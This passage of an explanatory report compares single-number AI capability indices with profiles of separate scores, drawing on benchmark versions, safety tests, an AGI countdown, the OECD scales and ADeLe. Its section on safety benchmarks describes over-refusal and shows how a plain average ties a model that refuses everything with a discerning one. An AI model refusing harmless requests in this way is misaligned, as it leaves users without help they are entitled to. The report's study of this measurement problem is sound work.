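| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Only the tests changed between the two versions of the index, but the gap between Kimi and the same leading model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi went from two points ahead of Astra to 11 behind. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had tied with Astra at its launch in September, was now seven points behind Astra. Opus scored 58 on both versions, but this is a coincidence, since a point on one version isn't the same unit as a point on the other.

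For version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, added two, revised three and left four components unchanged. Those four make up only 35% of the new version. Its published results show where Kimi's scores fell relative to Opus's.

| Component | Share of index | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
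| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five | 50% | – | – | About 1 or less |

Kimi's FrontierCode score is at most 28, because that was the best result for any open-weight model. Nearly all of the gap came from four tests that Artificial Analysis had just added or revised. On the other half of the index, the two models were almost level, much as they had been on version 4.3.

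There are at least three possible reasons. Kimi may simply be weaker at scientific work, which is now a quarter of the index. Moonshot may have trained it on material that resembled the older public tests, an advantage that would shrink now that 60% of the index uses private questions or held-out answers. Harder questions also widen the gaps between models' scores. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. If Opus and Kimi could both always solve those 30, their gap on the full set would be about 9 points instead of 16. The published scores aren't enough to separate these reasons, so it isn't clear that 12 is the more accurate figure.

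There were other figures besides 3 and 12. When version 5 came out, Kimi could not yet be downloaded, and the best models with published weights scored 32, which made the gap 26 points. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, but also that it had reached a closed US model's level within 93 days, according to Artificial Analysis's other index. The article cited the 93 days as a sign that the gap was narrowing.

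A model's score also depends on how much effort its user selects. Opus 5.5 scores between 35 and 58 depending on this setting, and that 23-point range is nearly twice its lead over Kimi. At low effort, it scores one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, at maximum effort. Effort settings matter more than they used to, since the range doubled from 10 points in the previous version of GPT Sol to 20 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

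Composite scores published at different times can mislead when compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, a score of 57 in July, but its later *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists the model at 44, presumably because the tests had changed. Someone who compared K3's 57 from July with the new model's 55 from October would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

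A better index would prevent that last mistake. When a statistics office changes the basket of goods in a price index, it can price both baskets for an overlapping period and link the two series. Artificial Analysis could do the same with versions of its index. Printing the version next to every score would also help, and would be easier. But even with linked versions, a buyer would need the separate scores to tell whether Kimi is 3 points behind or 12, because that depends on the work. Six different models lead at least one of the nine components, and Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored little more than half as high as Opus on scientific workflows.

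### A tie on the index, 17 points apart in the office

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, so the index's formula gives them about the same expected score on every test. But on Hong's office tasks, Fable averaged 82% of the employee standard and Astra averaged 65%.

Converting the gap between 65% and 82% on the office tasks into index points roughly shows how much a tied score can hide. The gap would equal about 4 points if the slope for office tasks were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about 11 if it were as flat as WeirdML's. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that is three to nine months of progress. Nobody has measured the slope for office tasks, so this range is only an illustration.

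The gap most likely arises because the index consists mostly of tests with checkable answers, whereas office work also requires judgement about what matters. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Questions with one right answer reveal little about these weaknesses. The direction of the gap also fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude models tended to do better at office and computer tasks than their overall level implied. However, the tasks came from one organisation and were graded by its standards, so another office might find a smaller gap or none.

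Fable's 82% is itself an average, and it could mislead readers into thinking the model does four jobs in five properly. No model met the standard on any task. The best result was two Claude models reaching a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. So a manager should treat Fable and Astra the same when handing over a job completely, but should probably prefer Fable for a draft to repair.

I don't think a better general index would have shown this. Epoch AI could add the office tasks as another benchmark, but with about 40 others included, the score would barely change, and the formula would treat most of the difference between the two models as noise. Giving office work much more weight would make the index more useful to people who run offices but misleading for mathematicians. A separate score for office work solves the problem for both groups. It would be expensive to keep up to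 date, though, because the models rated their own output above better human work, which makes them poor substitutes for human graders.

People also use the index for more than its stated purpose. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a single scale "for comparing models over time". A scale can do that well and still be a bad guide to choosing between two models released within a few months of each other.

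### Safety tests that reward opposite behaviour

A model can improve on most ability tests without getting worse at others, but safety tests can conflict with each other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. The easiest way to raise the first two scores is to refuse more often, which lowers the third.

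Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how strong this opposition is. They ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and compared abilities across the 134 that had a valid score on every question. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models almost identically. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard lie at −0.67 and −0.77. The average of the three correlations is therefore

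(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) / 3 ≈ −0.18

Here is what averaging the three tests would do to some invented models.

| Behaviour | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average of the three tests | Harmful and harmless weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 50 |
| Refuses 70% of harmful requests, answers 60% of harmless ones | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67 | 65 |

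A model that refuses every request is useless, but on a plain average of the three tests it ties with a model that can often tell which requests to refuse. The always-refusing model scores this well only because two of the tests reward refusal.

The average also separates models poorly. If three tests have the same spread and an average correlation of r, the spread of their mean is √((1 + 2r) / 3) times the spread of one test. With r at −0.18, this ratio is 0.46, compared with 0.96 if all three tests correlated at 0.89. Averaging cancels most of the difference between a strict model and a permissive one, and random error makes up more of the remaining spread.

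This is a warning about an average anyone could calculate from standard tests, and I know of no company that chose the wrong model because of one. But the problem extends to all eight tests. One factor explains 47% of the variation between models, while three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness is 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost no help in predicting whether it answers truthfully.

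The names of the tests are an unreliable guide to which ones belong together. Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal, but it groups with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. AdvBench, another refusal test, groups with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only tests in the set scored by searching answers for particular strings of text, so some of their agreement may come from the scoring.

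Weighting harmful and harmless requests equally, as in the last column of the table, fixes the worst fault, because any blanket policy then scores 50. However, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones scores 65, and so does a model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. A homework helper for children and an assistant for toxicologists need different models, and the composite score can't be used to tell which of these two models suits which use.

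Separate scores require little testing here, so the usual excuse for combining them does not apply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three 25-question tests can recover the three abilities, using under 2% of the original questions.

### A countdown to AGI at 98%

The consultant Alan Thompson publishes *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026), which estimates as a percentage how close the world is to AGI. It reached 98% in July 2026, which most people would take to mean that AGI has nearly been achieved.

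Thompson follows AI news, decides when a development deserves a higher number, and records the date and the reason. These are some of the larger or more revealing steps:

| Date | Countdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31% to 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that could also control a robot |
| December 2023 | 61% to 64% | A DeepMind system made new discoveries in mathematics |
| February 2024 | 66% to 70% | Sora, OpenAI's video generator |
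| September 2024 | 76% to 81% | OpenAI's o1 reasoning model |
| December 2024 | 84% to 88% | OpenAI's o3 reasoning model |
| March 2025 | 90% to 91% | An AI-written paper passed peer review |
| January 2026 | 96% to 97% | Google and Boston Dynamics announced plans to put Gemini models in Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 97% to 98% | Gemini Robotics 2 controlled entire humanoid robots |

Thompson's countdown has no published rule for how many points an event adds. He raised it four points for a video generator and one for a peer-reviewed paper. In January 2026 he raised it for a plan, before the robots had done anything with the new models. In September 2024 he recorded that a humanoid robot had made coffee in an unfamiliar house, which is on his own list of things an average person can do, but he did not raise the countdown.

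The 98% isn't the share of abilities AI has passed on that list either. The list has 15 abilities, including speaking two languages, detecting smells and assembling IKEA furniture. In the July entry, Thompson leaves the furniture test open and notes that Google's robot screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time. Even if AI had passed the other 14, the share would be 93%.

Thompson also defines the goal in two ways, as the level of an average human and as a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect". A machine could meet the first definition and be far from meeting the second. The countdown includes achievements by many separate systems, so it could approach 100% without any one system having all the abilities. In October 2025 the countdown stood at 95%, while Hendrycks's team first scored GPT-5 at 58%.

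The countdown is even less suitable for judging speed. It rose by 24 points in 2024, by 8 in 2025 and by 2 in the first seven months of 2026. Someone who extended the 2024 rate would have expected AGI around the middle of 2025, and someone who looked at the whole series would think AI progress had slowed to about a seventh of its former pace, though time horizons were doubling faster than before. Part of the reason is that the scale ends at 100, so a person who awards points generously at first has to award fewer near the top or else declare that AGI has arrived. In February 2025 Thompson expected the countdown to reach 100% as soon as multimodal models were working in humanoid bodies, but it gained one point in July 2026, when Google's models were controlling whole humanoids.

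To Thompson's credit, the dated log makes these criticisms possible, since anyone can look up a step and dispute it. Thompson also held the number at 97% through five more robot announcements in the first half of 2026.

An index with tests, pass marks and points set in advance, as in *A Definition of AGI*, would fix much of this, and its score would have a definite meaning. But no such percentage shows how much time remains, because the last requirement may take longer than all the others combined. A short list of what AI still can't do, including furniture assembly, would be more useful than the 98%.

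### A steady line at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind used an internal index of its models' capabilities to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. The index had risen at a steady rate, and the first finding in the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Argon itself scored above the trend. Decrypt reported that month that the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

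The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026), a Chinese article published the next day, also attributes the improvement to RSI.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose the index rises by 10 points one year, all from people's work. The next year research gets harder and the same people add only 7 points, but AI adds 3, so the index again rises by 10. AI now accounts for 30% of the gain, which most people would call a major factor, yet the index is rising no faster than before. A steady index is therefore good evidence against a sudden takeoff but poor evidence about how much of the work AI is doing, because that depends on how much the index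 would have risen without AI.

Whether progress looks "steady" also depends on the index's scale, as it does for Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Only Argon's score is above the trend. More computing power may well explain it, but AI that helps researchers use their computing power better would also raise the score, and the index can't separate the two causes.

The two statements also came at different times and in different settings. The October report assessed Argon, and Google had released more Gemini 4 models by the time of the interview. A finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a safety report, while Kavukcuoglu had a comeback to explain. According to DeepTech, the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. These motives don't make either statement false, but they are reasons to want more than a sentence from each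 side.

The index can't support the conclusion people may draw from it, though I wouldn't call it wrong. The disagreement is about causes, so a better index of capability wouldn't help. Breaking research into parts would help more, and the report's second finding, that some components are becoming automated while people stay involved, is a start. The next step would be to publish, for each part, how many hours people spent, how much computing they used and how much of the work AI did. Google DeepMind could also give two similar teams the same computing budget for a few months, allow only one to use AI agents, and compare how far each team improved a model. The internal index would be a reasonable way to measure that improvement.

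## What is gained and lost by reporting a profile

Breaking a total into its parts also has disadvantages. A profile needs more data than a total, gives companies more results to choose from when they advertise, and often makes it impossible to say which system is ahead. A single number is therefore better for some purposes.

### Jobs that need one number

A latent-trait index such as Epoch AI's can compare models that were never run on the same tests, and it can keep rising after older tests saturate. This makes it useful in other research, including research on prices. Statisticians usually track prices by following the same product from month to month. That works badly for AI, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. If a company keeps one model at $10 and releases a far more capable one at $10, buyers can get more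 for the same money even though no price has changed.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of the price per token for a fixed level of capability by fitting one capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and combining it with 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following each model's own price gives a fall of only 7% a year. The data could not show whether the price of a completed task also fell.

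A price index can adjust for several measures of quality separately, as economists have done for computers using clock speed, memory and disk space. But every computer has a known clock speed, whereas no benchmark covers every AI model, so Zhu had to combine the scores that existed.

The study also shows the danger of relying on the distances between models. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998), but it could greatly change the estimated fall in prices, which ranged from 29% to 59% a year depending on the benchmarks and on how Zhu handled measurement error. This supports Lewis's view that such indices get the order roughly right but not the spacing.

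*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index to measure how far the language models tested in academic papers lag behind the best model available at the time of testing. The researchers found 18,574 papers that test language models and made this comparison where they could. The median gap was 10.45 index points, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers don't state when the testing took place, so the researchers often had to estimate the date. Among 746 papers that do state it, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or less than three months.

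Neither figure shows that a paper's conclusions are wrong, since a newer model might fail at the same medical diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor also report three sources of the problem separately: old models, cheaper versions of current models, and undisclosed settings. They leave readers to decide how much each matters.

Laws often need a single number because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. A company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and a regulator can check it without first defining intelligence.

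But a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model with less computing power and stay below the threshold. The Act therefore allows exceptions. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose the risks in question.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a profile of AI for policymakers who don't follow benchmarks. It has nine scales, each running from level 1, for problems AI solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024.

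| Ability | Level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Poor analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stay close to existing human work |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Brittle because of invented facts |
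| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor at judging its own knowledge |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, work with people |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales, according to OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. They used test results where available and their own judgement elsewhere.

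The ratings are easy to misread. They are all 2 or 3 partly because the experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones, so two abilities at level 3 may not be equally close to human ability. The ratings also cover several kinds of system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is an example of level 3 creativity, while language models typically reach level 2. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI, but a collection of specialised machines could meet that standard without any one of them being general.

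The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but no newer ratings appear to be public. The rating for problem solving would probably be higher today, but the rating for manipulation might not be. Level 3 in manipulation requires coping with changing surroundings, and Claude succeeded with Apple's robot arm mostly when the objects stayed still.

### Matching abilities to tasks

An employer can't tell from a language score of 3 whether a system will succeed at a particular task. ADeLe, a method by researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft, Princeton and other institutions, tries to predict this by rating tasks and models on the same scales.

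Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate each test question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people.

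A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, much like a 50% time horizon. To isolate one ability, the researchers use only questions that demand no more of any other ability than of the one they are measuring.

One example of the method uses DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small open model that scores 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. The model took four tests that supposedly all measure mathematical reasoning.

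| Test | Accuracy | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning: typically 2, 1 and 0 on the three scales |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at about level 4, sometimes 5 |

The four results average 56%, which would do little to help someone predict the model's score on the easiest or the hardest test. With the profile, they could expect the model to do well on GSM8K and badly on OlymMATH Hard, and could see that a lack of knowledge probably lowered its score on GPQA.

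For more exact predictions, the researchers train a small program on each model's past results to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will get it right. They measure the program's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the average over 15 models was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of a question did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

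Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted that o1 would succeed would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

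### Separate limits for separate dangers

AI developers' safety frameworks use separate scores because a model's weakness at hacking doesn't offset its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels separately for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any category needs safeguards against that danger before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also set separate thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

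In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High risk in the biological and chemical category but not in the other two categories. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Suppose OpenAI scored each category out of 10 and required safeguards above 7. A model that scored 9, 1 and 2 would average 4, so applying that limit to the average would require no safeguards.

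Setting a separate limit for each ability can still miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. A model that scores just below the hacking limit but can work alone for days might be more dangerous than one that hacks better but needs constant help. So developers also have to test whether a model can carry out whole sequences of harmful actions.

### What a profile costs

Each score in a profile is noisier than a single total score based on all the questions. If a model gets about half of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its total score is about 1.6 points. If testers divide the questions equally among ten abilities, the standard error for each ability is 5 points. Two equally good models would differ on most abilities by luck alone. If the errors are independent, each model's largest lead over the other would average about 11 points. ADeLe has a similar problem despite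 its size, because its scores for social understanding depend on only about 300 questions.

A company can advertise such a lead without lying, and companies already describe their models' strengths more fully than their weaknesses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on what they disclosed. On average, they met 62% of the criteria on capabilities and 24% of those on risks, and only two demonstrated their models' limitations. These figures are three years old, but companies still have the same incentive. Choosing the tests in advance and publishing every result would leave less room for selective reporting. A total with fixed weights also leaves less room for it, unless a company chooses among several totals.

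People also disagree about which dimensions a profile should include. Hendrycks's team and Google DeepMind disagree about speed, for example, and the OECD has scales for robots but ADeLe does not. The ADeLe team argues that the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which abilities predict success. Its own results on this point are hard to reconcile. In the preprint, six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set, but Zhou and colleagues write in the published version that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

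Finally, a profile may not produce a ranking. GPT-5 does rank above GPT-4, because it scored at least as high in all ten of the Hendrycks team's domains, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A clear ranking is less likely among current rivals, since six different models lead at least one part of the Intelligence Index. A profile therefore leaves a buyer who can afford only one model to decide which abilities matter most.

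### Why neither form is enough for new tasks

Brett Reynolds, who proposed weighting abilities by how central they are, argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) that neither a profile nor a total is enough by itself to predict how a system will do at work, though a profile may seem safer. A conclusion is *projectible* if there is good reason to extend it from the cases tested to other, specified cases.

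The argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date. Similarly, high scores in law, mathematics and coding fit both the idea that a system is generally capable and the idea that it is good at short, self-contained questions like those in its training data. Testing a fourth subject in the same format wouldn't show which is true, but changing the format might.

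People also combine results that don't belong together. In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an AI research tool. These two results don't show that the finished memos are sound. If the tool misses an important case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both percentages are correct.

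Even results about the same memos can mislead when combined. Suppose a strong system mostly makes omissions, which are hard to notice, and a weak one mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch. These numbers are invented:

| Per 100 memos | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defects the lawyers catch | 5 | 29 |
| Defects that remain | 5 | 1 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1.5 | 4.5 |

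The lawyers catch 34 of the 40 defects, or 85%. If we applied that rate to both systems, we would predict that the strong one produces better finished memos, but it produces worse ones. A profile with a separate score for law wouldn't prevent this mistake, because that score doesn't show which errors lawyers notice.

Reynolds recommends testing the intended use directly. In a made-up trial, a law firm takes 200 past requests of each of two types, has lawyers list the correct authorities in advance, and scores the finished memos. It will accept the tool for a type of request only if no memo contains an untraceable citation and the firm can be confident that fewer than 3% of memos are defective. One type passes with one defective memo, and the other fails with 18. The firm can then use the tool for the type that passed, until the model or database changes, without knowing whether the model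 is good at legal reasoning in general.

Few firms could afford such a trial for every task. ADeLe offers cheaper evidence, and its researchers tested its predictions on held-out benchmarks. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75, which gives some idea of how much accuracy such predictions lose on unfamiliar material. But those benchmarks consist of questions for a model to answer, so the results don't cover what happens when lawyers, databases and clients are involved.

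### Ways to combine the two

The simplest compromise is to publish a composite score with its parts, as Bommasani and colleagues did. BLOOMZ, an open model, averaged 52% across their 13 areas of transparency, and GPT-4 averaged 47%. BLOOMZ's developers met 86% of the criteria on the people who prepared its training data but none on risks, while OpenAI met 14% of the criteria on those workers and 57% on risks. Someone worried about working conditions and someone worried about misuse would rank the two differently. Publishing the parts takes almost no extra work, but readers can still ignore everything except the composite score.

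Minimum thresholds, or gates, make the separate scores harder to ignore. A hospital could reject every system that makes too many dangerous errors and rank the rest by total score.

Letting users choose the weights works better when people want different things. In 2011 the OECD launched its Better Life Index, which let website visitors decide how much housing, income, health and other topics counted when comparing countries. An AI index could do the same, but users would need to see the range of scores for each ability as well as its name. If every model scores between 95 and 98 on reading, reading can add at most 1.5 points to the gap between two models, even with half the weight. Users should also choose their weights before they see the ranking, or they may pick weights that favour a model they already like.

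The weights can also come from the work. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the nine ratings of AI with what each occupation requires and gives each occupation a single gap. A simplified version, with invented job requirements, shows the idea:

| Ability | AI's level | Office clerk needs | Electrician needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 | 4 |
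| **Total shortfall** | | **0** | **3** |

The total counts only shortfalls, so language ability beyond what a job needs can't make up for AI's clumsiness. In the OECD's results, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and falls furthest short in jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. The same profile therefore gives a different total for each job. A small gap means AI may be able to do much of the work, but whether employers use it also depends on regulation, how they organise the work and what people want machines to do.
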